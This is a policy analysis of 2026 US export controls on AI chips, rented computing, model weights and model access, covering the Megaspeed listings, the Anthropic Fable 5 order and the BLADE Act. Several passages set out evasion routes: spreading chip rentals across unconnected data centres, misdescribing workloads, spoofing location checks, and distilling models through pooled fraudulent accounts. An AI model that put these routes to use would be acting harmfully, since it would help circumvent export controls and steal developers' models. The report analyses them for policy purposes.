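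The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers that are located, or have a parent company, in China and some other countries. A designer like Sophgo would therefore have to get approval in future, or its manufacturer would normally need a licence. This is a much better defence than waiting for someone to take apart the finished product.

### Rented computing abroad

A Chinese company can get computing power by using chips in another country instead of importing them. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes a reported case in which a Chinese company's engineers carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, built AI models on American chips in data centres there and planned to take the models home. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, but this plan would not have required one because the chips stayed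 in Malaysia.

Renting out the computing power of advanced AI chips became a big business. National Law Review (2026) reports that as the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of these chips. It suggests that some of the chips were probably smuggled onwards, but asks why anyone would smuggle them when they could apparently sell the computing power to China legally. A surge in Malaysian imports could mean smuggling, rental to Chinese companies or ordinary local demand, and customs figures don't distinguish between them.

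### Megaspeed: allegations and findings

Megaspeed, a data-centre operator based in Singapore, is suspected of the first of these and openly in business to do the second. It began as a spin-off of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. It bought about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which attributes the purchase figure to Bloomberg's review of trade records. The main events are:

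- **2023:** A controlling stake in Megaspeed changes hands, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.
- **2024:** The Commerce Department opens an inquiry after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion.
- **May 2025:** Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.
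- **17 November 2026:** The Commerce and Justice Departments publish a joint statement on the investigation, which the Justice Department now leads.
- **23 November 2026:** BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, with immediate effect. Shipments already on their way get 30 days' grace.

Megaspeed is alleged to have passed Nvidia chips to China. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that investigators have also been examining who really owns the company. Its ownership also matters for the headquarters test, because a hidden Chinese parent would have brought Megaspeed under the licence requirement from the start.

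BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" that the seven companies were involved in diversion or would become involved, which requires far less proof than a conviction. It has not found that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and the Justice Department had not charged the company when BIS listed it. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, including US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

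The other six companies are Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), an official told reporters that all had some link to Megaspeed. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* describes Speedmatrix as Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. NextShark, citing Bloomberg, describes Apex as Alibaba's unit in Singapore. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

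BIS listed Megaspeed almost 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. In the meantime, Nvidia knew to avoid Megaspeed, but a reseller of used servers who searched the Entity List would have found no warning. In CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames the Commerce Department, saying that other agencies had wanted the listing for months. Before the listing, officials had checked a site and interviewed people. They may have delayed the listing to protect the investigation, but BIS was also holding back many unrelated listings at the time.

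Critics have also questioned the form of the listing. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, points out that BIS left out "Footnote 4", which it had attached to earlier listings of this kind. The note extends a listing to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, as the Huawei rule did for Bosch's German sensors. The omission matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan.

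BIS replies that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip without a licence is illegal wherever the chip was made. Tom's Hardware agrees that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD. The omission probably matters only for less powerful foreign-made chips, which that rule does not cover.

Neither the listing nor Nvidia's own ban took away the equipment Megaspeed already had. Malaysia's response could make that equipment hard to use, because servers need a building, power and a network connection. According to NextShark, the Malaysian government will tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

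### The remote-access rule, step by step

BIS's rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November 2026, four days before the listings. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS is worried that companies from arms-embargoed countries could use rented chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack infrastructure through computer networks or upset the military balance. The rule adds a control on who uses controlled chips, without changing the technical thresholds for those chips.

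Consider again the Texan distributor that wants to sell servers to a Malaysian data-centre company. It needs a licence if the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP in total to companies covered by the headquarters test. For H100s, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The data centre can therefore provide these customers with 757 H100s, and the 758th takes it over the limit. National Law Review has worked out the equivalent for other hardware:

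| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

Whether this is a lot depends on the user. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send each customer more than twice this amount, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence. But 757 H100s are still a substantial resource. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, a leading open model when it appeared in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. H800s calculate about as fast as H100s, so 757 H100s could do the same work in about five months. A company trying to match the best models of late 2026 would need far more.

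**Linked data centres.** When data centres share resources and workloads as a single system, BIS counts their combined capacity towards the threshold, even if they are connected only digitally. If a Malaysian site provides 500 H100s to Chinese companies and a linked site in Thailand provides another 300, the total is 800 and the distributor needs a licence.

**Indirect customers.** The distributor also has to consider what the data centre's other customers are doing. Suppose a Singaporean software company with no Chinese owners rents the chips to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, which may be three contracts away from the distributor. Holland & Knight explain that this counts as computing for the Shenzhen company.

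**Customer checks.** To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, the distributor must find out how the data centre screens its own customers and be able to give BIS that information. The screening must cover direct and indirect ownership or control. BIS's chip rule therefore includes the control test that OFAC leaves out of its 50 percent rule, which raises the problem of how a seller can find out about informal influence. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the distributor knew, unless the distributor resolves the doubt before shipping.

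**Changes after delivery.** The distributor must tell the data centre that starting a restricted use later will require BIS's permission. Whoever has the chips must then get that permission, even if they had no part in importing them. Data centres that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing to the covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. BIS has not defined "significant", but lawyers expect it to mean at least 12 million TPP.

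**Country licences.** Because the buyer is in Malaysia, the distributor needs a licence for the servers even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. The same applies to buyers in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces export controls and works with American officials. If the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the distributor can instead file monthly reports, which must include details such as the parties, product, TPP and quantity, according to another National Law Review (2026) article.

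BIS has also tried to discourage the business from moving to a sixth country. It can add countries to the licence requirement, and according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department may respond with import restrictions or listings if a government tolerates evasion. The control on data centres applies worldwide.

### What the threshold misses

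BIS says that a rule from 2023 already required a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements. In each row below, a data centre rents H100s to a single Chinese customer:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the customer | 2023 rule, as BIS reads it | November 2026 threshold |
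|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | Licence needed | Below |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | Below half | Licence needed |
| 1,500 | 700 | Below half | Below |

A Chinese company could try to repeat the arrangement in the last row by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. It would get 7,000 chips without any site reaching either limit. This would be little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites would presumably make them count as linked. It would work much better for running a finished model for millions of users, because each site can answer requests independently.

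BIS also exempts computing that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank videos or products, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. But the same chips can run both kinds of system, and an operator that rents out whole servers may not be able to tell which kind its customer is running. A customer could therefore evade the controls by misdescribing its work, as it could by giving a false company name.

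The largest omission is probably the United States. National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover a chip in Virginia, because the chip has not left the country. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Malaysia might rent the same computing power from an American data centre. American investigators could inspect that data centre more easily, but they would need to be given a reason to.

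### Can BIS control a service?

Export law traditionally applies to things that cross a border. BIS itself used to advise that its rules did not cover companies that provide computing capacity, because they did not send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud computing. It is hard to see why BIS needed the bill if it already had that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law.

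BIS answers that it is controlling the chips, which are subject to its rules wherever they are. This is convincing when the Texan distributor ships new servers, because they leave the United States and BIS has long regulated exports according to how the buyer will use them. It is less convincing when a Malaysian company already has the chips and only changes customers. BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips stay in the same rack and the same company still owns them.

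BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is also open to challenge. The rule required a licence for chips that an exporter sent "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and did not expressly mention rented computing. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. A company that relied on the earlier advice has a strong complaint about fairness, even if a court accepted BIS's reading.

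The government was itself divided. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency's own regulation. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. An agency that did not want a rule may be slow to enforce it. An act of Congress would settle the question of authority and be harder for a later administration to undo.

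### Approved buyers, location checks and faster listing

Lists of approved buyers suit advanced chips fairly well. A few manufacturers make nearly all of these chips, the buyers are mostly large organisations, and data centres take long enough to build that a few weeks of checks need not delay them much. But an approved buyer may later start serving different customers, so checks have to continue after approval.

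Location checks could help with that. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with location verification. In late November 2026 Gulf News reported that bipartisan export-control bills were on track to be attached to the year-end defence legislation, which would be the obvious way for such a bill to pass.

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because even a signal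 travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum could not make that round trip in 10 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Malaysia. Its owner could also keep it offline, or someone could extract the secret key and sign replies from a computer in Singapore. The check is most useful for clearing honest owners quickly, so that inspectors can visit the sites whose chips do not respond. If Megaspeed's chips all responded from Southeast Asia, that would be good evidence against the smuggling allegation.

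Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software, which smugglers presumably will not install. Compulsory checks would raise suspicion in China, where the internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, including possible tracking. Location checks also cannot detect rented computing, because the chip is where its owner says it is.

Faster listing would help most against buyers that still need deliveries. Senator Pete Ricketts has proposed a bill that would require a decision within 30 days on whether to list Megaspeed, according to Gulf News. A general deadline would keep approved names from waiting indefinitely for political reasons. If BIS had listed Megaspeed within 30 days of Nvidia's ban, other suppliers would have had a public warning 16 months earlier. Listing Megaspeed then would not have recovered the equipment, and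 a quick public listing can prompt a suspect to destroy records before investigators arrive. BIS could reduce that risk by first sending is-informed letters to the few companies able to supply advanced chips.

### Names or classes

The argument for broad classes is strongest for advanced chips because listing a company late does little to keep chips from it. TSMC made millions of processors for Sophgo before BIS listed Sophgo, and Megaspeed had billions of dollars' worth of equipment before anyone outside the investigation had reason to avoid it. A headquarters test covers a new Chinese subsidiary before its first order, and a country licence requires an unknown local company to explain itself before delivery.

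But officials have to define a class by something they can observe, and a company's headquarters are a rough guide to its behaviour. Under the new country rule, Google or Microsoft can receive chips in Malaysia without an individual licence, while an honest Malaysian competitor has to apply. Yet Hao Global, the company in the $160 million case, was American. The headquarters test also depends on accurate information about ownership. A Chinese company can pass it by putting its data centre in the name of a trusted Singaporean, much as Vekselberg's companies tried to pass OFAC's test.

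Broad rules also take the government more work to administer. If a country has 200 companies that buy advanced chips and five of them are fronts, BIS has to handle licence applications from all 200. If it approves most of them with little scrutiny, the fronts will probably get through too. If it examines each one carefully, honest buyers will have to wait, and some may eventually turn to Chinese chips, which would weaken the control and help the companies it was meant to hold back.

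Controls on whole classes of companies are also subject to political bargaining. The United States opened case-by-case review for chips like the H200 to a whole country at once, and it left exporters unsure for about a year whether the headquarters test applied outside China. Relaxing a class control benefits every company in the class, while bargaining away a listing benefits only one.

On balance, the rules for advanced chips should first cover classes of companies, then name any companies those classes miss. The case for this is weaker for ordinary goods, which have too many buyers to check and which a listed company can often get from another supplier. For chips, the first useful evidence may come after 17 February 2027, when data centres that already serve Chinese companies will need a licence to continue. If few apply, the customers may have left or the data centres may be hiding them,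 and BIS will have to send inspectors to find out which.

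## Model weights and access to AI models

A company that cannot get enough advanced chips to train a leading AI model may still be able to use one that somebody else has trained. It can obtain a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It can use the model over a network while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Or it can ask the model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation.

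| What the control covers | What a listed actor needs | Can anyone take it back later? | Who can check identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | One copy of a file, and chips to run it | No | Whoever hands over the file, and nobody once it is public |
| Remote access | A working account, its own or somebody else's | Yes, at any time | The developer or a reseller, often only for the direct customer |
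| Distillation | Enough answers to train on | The account, but not the answers | The same companies, while the questions are coming in |

### One copy is enough

Once a copy of a model's weights has been smuggled into China, people there can make as many more copies as they want, whereas each smuggled H100 provides only one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection.

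This makes a list of names very fragile. Suppose a developer gives its weights to 50 approved companies, and each has a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of losing them to a thief or a dishonest employee. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is about 40% in the first year and 78% over three years. After that, a listed company can get the weights from anyone who has them, including people who never dealt with the developer, and adding names to the list doesn't remove the copies.

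A stolen copy of a model gets no updates, so it falls behind as newer models appear, and serving it to many users takes a lot of hardware. Chip controls therefore still matter after a leak, because they limit how much a listed company can use the model.

In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A listed company can then get them without using a front company, and doing so usually isn't evasion, because American export rules generally do not cover published software and technology. If the developer later withdraws the weights, it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

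A government that wants to keep weights from particular companies therefore has to decide who may hold a copy, and how securely they must store it, before the weights leave the developer. The United States adopted such a control once.

### The weight control of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some AI models on the Commerce Control List for the first time. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the rule applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. That much training would take 20,000 H100s nearly five months at 40% of their peak speed.

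Exporters needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world, and could expect a refusal if the recipient was headquartered outside a group of trusted countries, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains. An exception let companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners keep weights in most foreign countries, though not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, if the data centre met security standards. The rule also covered weights that a foreign developer had trained on chips made with American technology. Like the main chip controls, it classified recipients by where they were headquartered, while other lists covered named actors.

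BIS exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption is sensible because restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model. But it meant that a developer in China could end the controls on weaker American models by publishing the weights of a stronger one. In January 2025, no known open model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

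The threshold was a rough guide to what a model could do. A common rule of thumb puts training operations at six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Training even a model as strong as V3 therefore took only about a thirtieth of the operations that would have brought a closed model under the rule.

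These controls were never tested. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. BIS gave up enforcement two days before that deadline. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS rescinded it in the November 2026 rule on rented chips. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS wrote in the new rule that the earlier one "has never been enforced".

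### A letter to one supplier

By then the Commerce Department had controlled two AI models in a different way. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work.

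Three days later, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export either model to any destination or to release it to any foreign national, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. US citizens and lawful permanent residents did not count as foreign. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control to target specific AI models.

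The government had heard of a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn, Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He was describing a risk, which does not mean that any such user had obtained access.

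The two sides disagree about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the finding narrow and maintains that other developers' models offered the same capability. Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its model. The government was already in a dispute with the company, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected the government was singling Anthropic out.

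Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that earlier is-informed letters, like the one about SMIC, concerned sales to particular customers. The June letter named only the supplier, Anthropic. Its ban applied equally to a Chinese intelligence officer and a Canadian programmer, and either could still have signed up with a rival developer because the letter bound only Anthropic.

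### Why every customer lost access

Within hours, Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

A developer can see a customer's account, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Often the developer doesn't deal with the user directly. National Law Review (2026) points out that companies build models into their internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. If a Canadian employee of an Ohio bank types a question into the bank's help desk, the developer sees a request from the bank.

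An imperfect check could have exposed Anthropic to large fines. If a developer had a million users, 300,000 of them foreign, and a check improvised over an evening correctly identified 99% of the foreigners, the developer would still serve 3,000 people it was supposed to refuse. If BIS counted each as one violation, the maximum civil fines would exceed $1.1 billion. BIS seldom imposes the maximum, but shutting the service down would carry no fine, even though it would cut off 700,000 people the control was not meant to reach.

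If a government writes a control that depends on distinctions the supplier can't verify, the control may be far broader in practice than on paper. Banks have the same effect on a smaller scale when they refuse honest importers because checking them costs too much. The government can avoid this by choosing a test the supplier can apply, or by giving the supplier time to build one. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on nationality. A similar order might therefore spare American users next time, though honest customers would have to prove their nationality, and a front company could still hire an American to use the model on its behalf.

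The partial restoration of 26 June avoided the problem by checking organisations instead of people. In a second letter, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed the risk of diversion and that Lutnick considered the safeguards appropriate. According to a source in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026), more than 100 companies and institutions had access, many of them among the largest in the country.

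The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable to everyone. Anthropic could check that version's hundred or so customers against an annex in an afternoon. This counterintuitive order follows from using an allowlist, which suits a product with a few vetted users but is nearly useless for one with millions of anonymous users.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners on the same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It did so at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for officials to examine powerful models before release. HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary the system can be when developers have just seen the alternative to taking part.

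The department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. DW reports that in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also strengthened Fable 5's safeguards and offered officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

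Accounts differ on how serious the weakness was. If it was serious, this was removal for cause, because the new safeguards eliminated the reason for the control. If it was minor, this was a bargain in which the government obtained lasting commitments by ending a control it had not needed.

### Is an answer an export?

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the United States on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, and it said losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The main legal question was whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner asks its model a question.

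The weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and the user sends text and gets text back. BIS's older advice favoured suppliers here, as it did with rented computing. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 on remote use of software that were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

The ban on foreigners inside the United States relied on the related idea of a "deemed export," under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

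Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's probable reply that distillation turns access into a slow transfer of the model. The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. BIS does not treat giving a foreign national a compiled program as a deemed export, although a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

The comparison is persuasive for an individual user. It is weaker for a company that sends millions of coordinated questions, because extraction at that scale is more than a bare possibility. Even then, distillation would justify limiting the volume of questions, or banning the training of other models on the answers, much more easily than it would justify banning one Canadian from asking one question.

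*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a sufficiently dangerous answer from a model might be controlled, and the user clearly receives the answer. On this view, a blanket ban is defensible only as a precaution, if the developer's filters cannot be trusted to stop such answers. However, the letter imposed the licence requirement on the models and identified no controlled item that their answers would help develop.

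The letter's stated legal basis was narrower than its scope. Lutnick cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users connected with a few countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about such users, but knows of no precedent for extending that concern to every foreigner. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

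No court ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims once access was restored. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate, as one would expect from a developer that loses revenue every day and deals with an agency whose decisions Congress has largely shielded from judicial review. Such disputes may therefore keep ending before a judge rules on the merits.

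### Developers' own ownership bans

Developers can refuse customers without waiting for a government to act, and they may know more about those customers than the government does. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported locations. Such a rule depends on where the user connects from, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can comply without disguising its location.

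Anthropic went further in September 2025, the same month BIS adopted its Affiliates Rule. Anthropic barred companies subject to control from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. A joint venture split exactly in half would not exceed that threshold, or the one in the British sanctions rules, but Anthropic's wording on control might still bar it. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

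Unlike the Affiliates Rule, a developer's terms of service are not subject to negotiation in trade talks, which makes them more durable in that respect. But the developer can change them at any time, and nobody outside the company checks how strictly it enforces them. The penalty for breaking them is usually a closed account.

A developer also has less information about its customers than an exporter of servers, whose product costs as much as a house and must be delivered to an address. An account with the developer may require only an email address and a payment card, and the customer can begin using the model within minutes.

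### Distillation through false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic did not offer its models in China at the time, so the three already faced a stricter ban than one that applied only to named companies. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a House committee.

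According to Anthropic, the companies bought access through intermediaries who resell it from large pools of accounts. One pool had more than 20,000 accounts at a time. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The intermediaries also mixed the companies' questions with those of ordinary customers, which made the pattern harder to spot.

The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Developers can detect a campaign by how similar the questions are across accounts and how closely they follow one another, but they will miss it if they check each customer separately.

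The same arithmetic applies to false accounts as to front companies, but the sums are much smaller. To illustrate with invented prices, if a false account costs $10, then 24,000 of them cost $240,000. If Anthropic closed accounts twice as fast, the buyer would need 48,000 and pay $480,000, which is trivial for a company that trains large models. If every account needed a verified business behind it, at $500 each, the original 24,000 would cost $12 million. Such checks would also put off some honest customers.

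It is harder to establish how much the answers help, but DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model gives some idea. DeepSeek trained a smaller open model on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had produced. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by large-scale trial and error, without R1's answers, the model solved 47%.

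In that case, the developer was distilling its own model, R1, and had full access to its written-out reasoning. American developers generally hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so each answer should be less useful to an outsider. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times as many examples.

Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused and has campaigned for stricter export controls, and outsiders cannot check its figures without the account records. Like BIS's enforcement files, the figures count only detected activity. They also do not show what the three companies did with the answers. To find out how much their models gained, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied material, and only the accused companies have the means to do that.

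### Two bills

The US Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, is a proposed response from two Republican and two Democratic senators. It went to committee on introduction. The bill as introduced would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify foreign parties that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models or had supplied the false accounts. The department would publish the names of recent attackers. Within 210 days, BIS would have to add the identified parties and any subsidiaries they own by 50% or more to the Entity List, and the President would have to freeze their American assets.

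Mandatory listing responds directly to BIS's reported delay over DeepSeek and other companies. The President could still waive the measures, but would have to certify to Congress that this served the national interest and explain why, so Congress would know about any decision not to act. The subsidiaries clause would apply whether or not the Affiliates Rule was in force.

The asset freeze would probably do more than the Entity List to cut off access to models. If answering questions over a network is not an export, a company on the Entity List can still buy a model's answers from American developers, but a freeze would bar them from selling to it. The company might argue that the answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the emergency powers behind such freezes. Either way, the company would keep any model it had already trained, and the penalties would restrict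 its later purchases of chips, software and services.

The bill's definition of an attack depends heavily on the developer's contract. Extraction counts if it breaks terms of service that forbid training other models on the outputs, and officials may infer the purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the questions. A private company could therefore broaden the grounds for a government listing by editing its terms. A foreign university that trained a small model on a few thousand answers might meet the definition, since the bill sets no minimum volume and would cover attackers from any foreign country.

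The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, addresses the question that Legion's lawsuit left open, but only for items that BIS's rules already cover. WilmerHale still described the bill as "proposed" on 18 November. If both chambers have not passed it by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again.

Even if the bill passes, BIS would need to establish that an AI model is an item under its rules and decide which models to control. It has just rescinded the only entry written for model weights. Mayer Brown suggests using BIS's temporary category for new technologies, which would let BIS publish one technical threshold for all developers instead of writing to each one. BIS would also have to decide which customers need a licence and give developers a test for identifying them.
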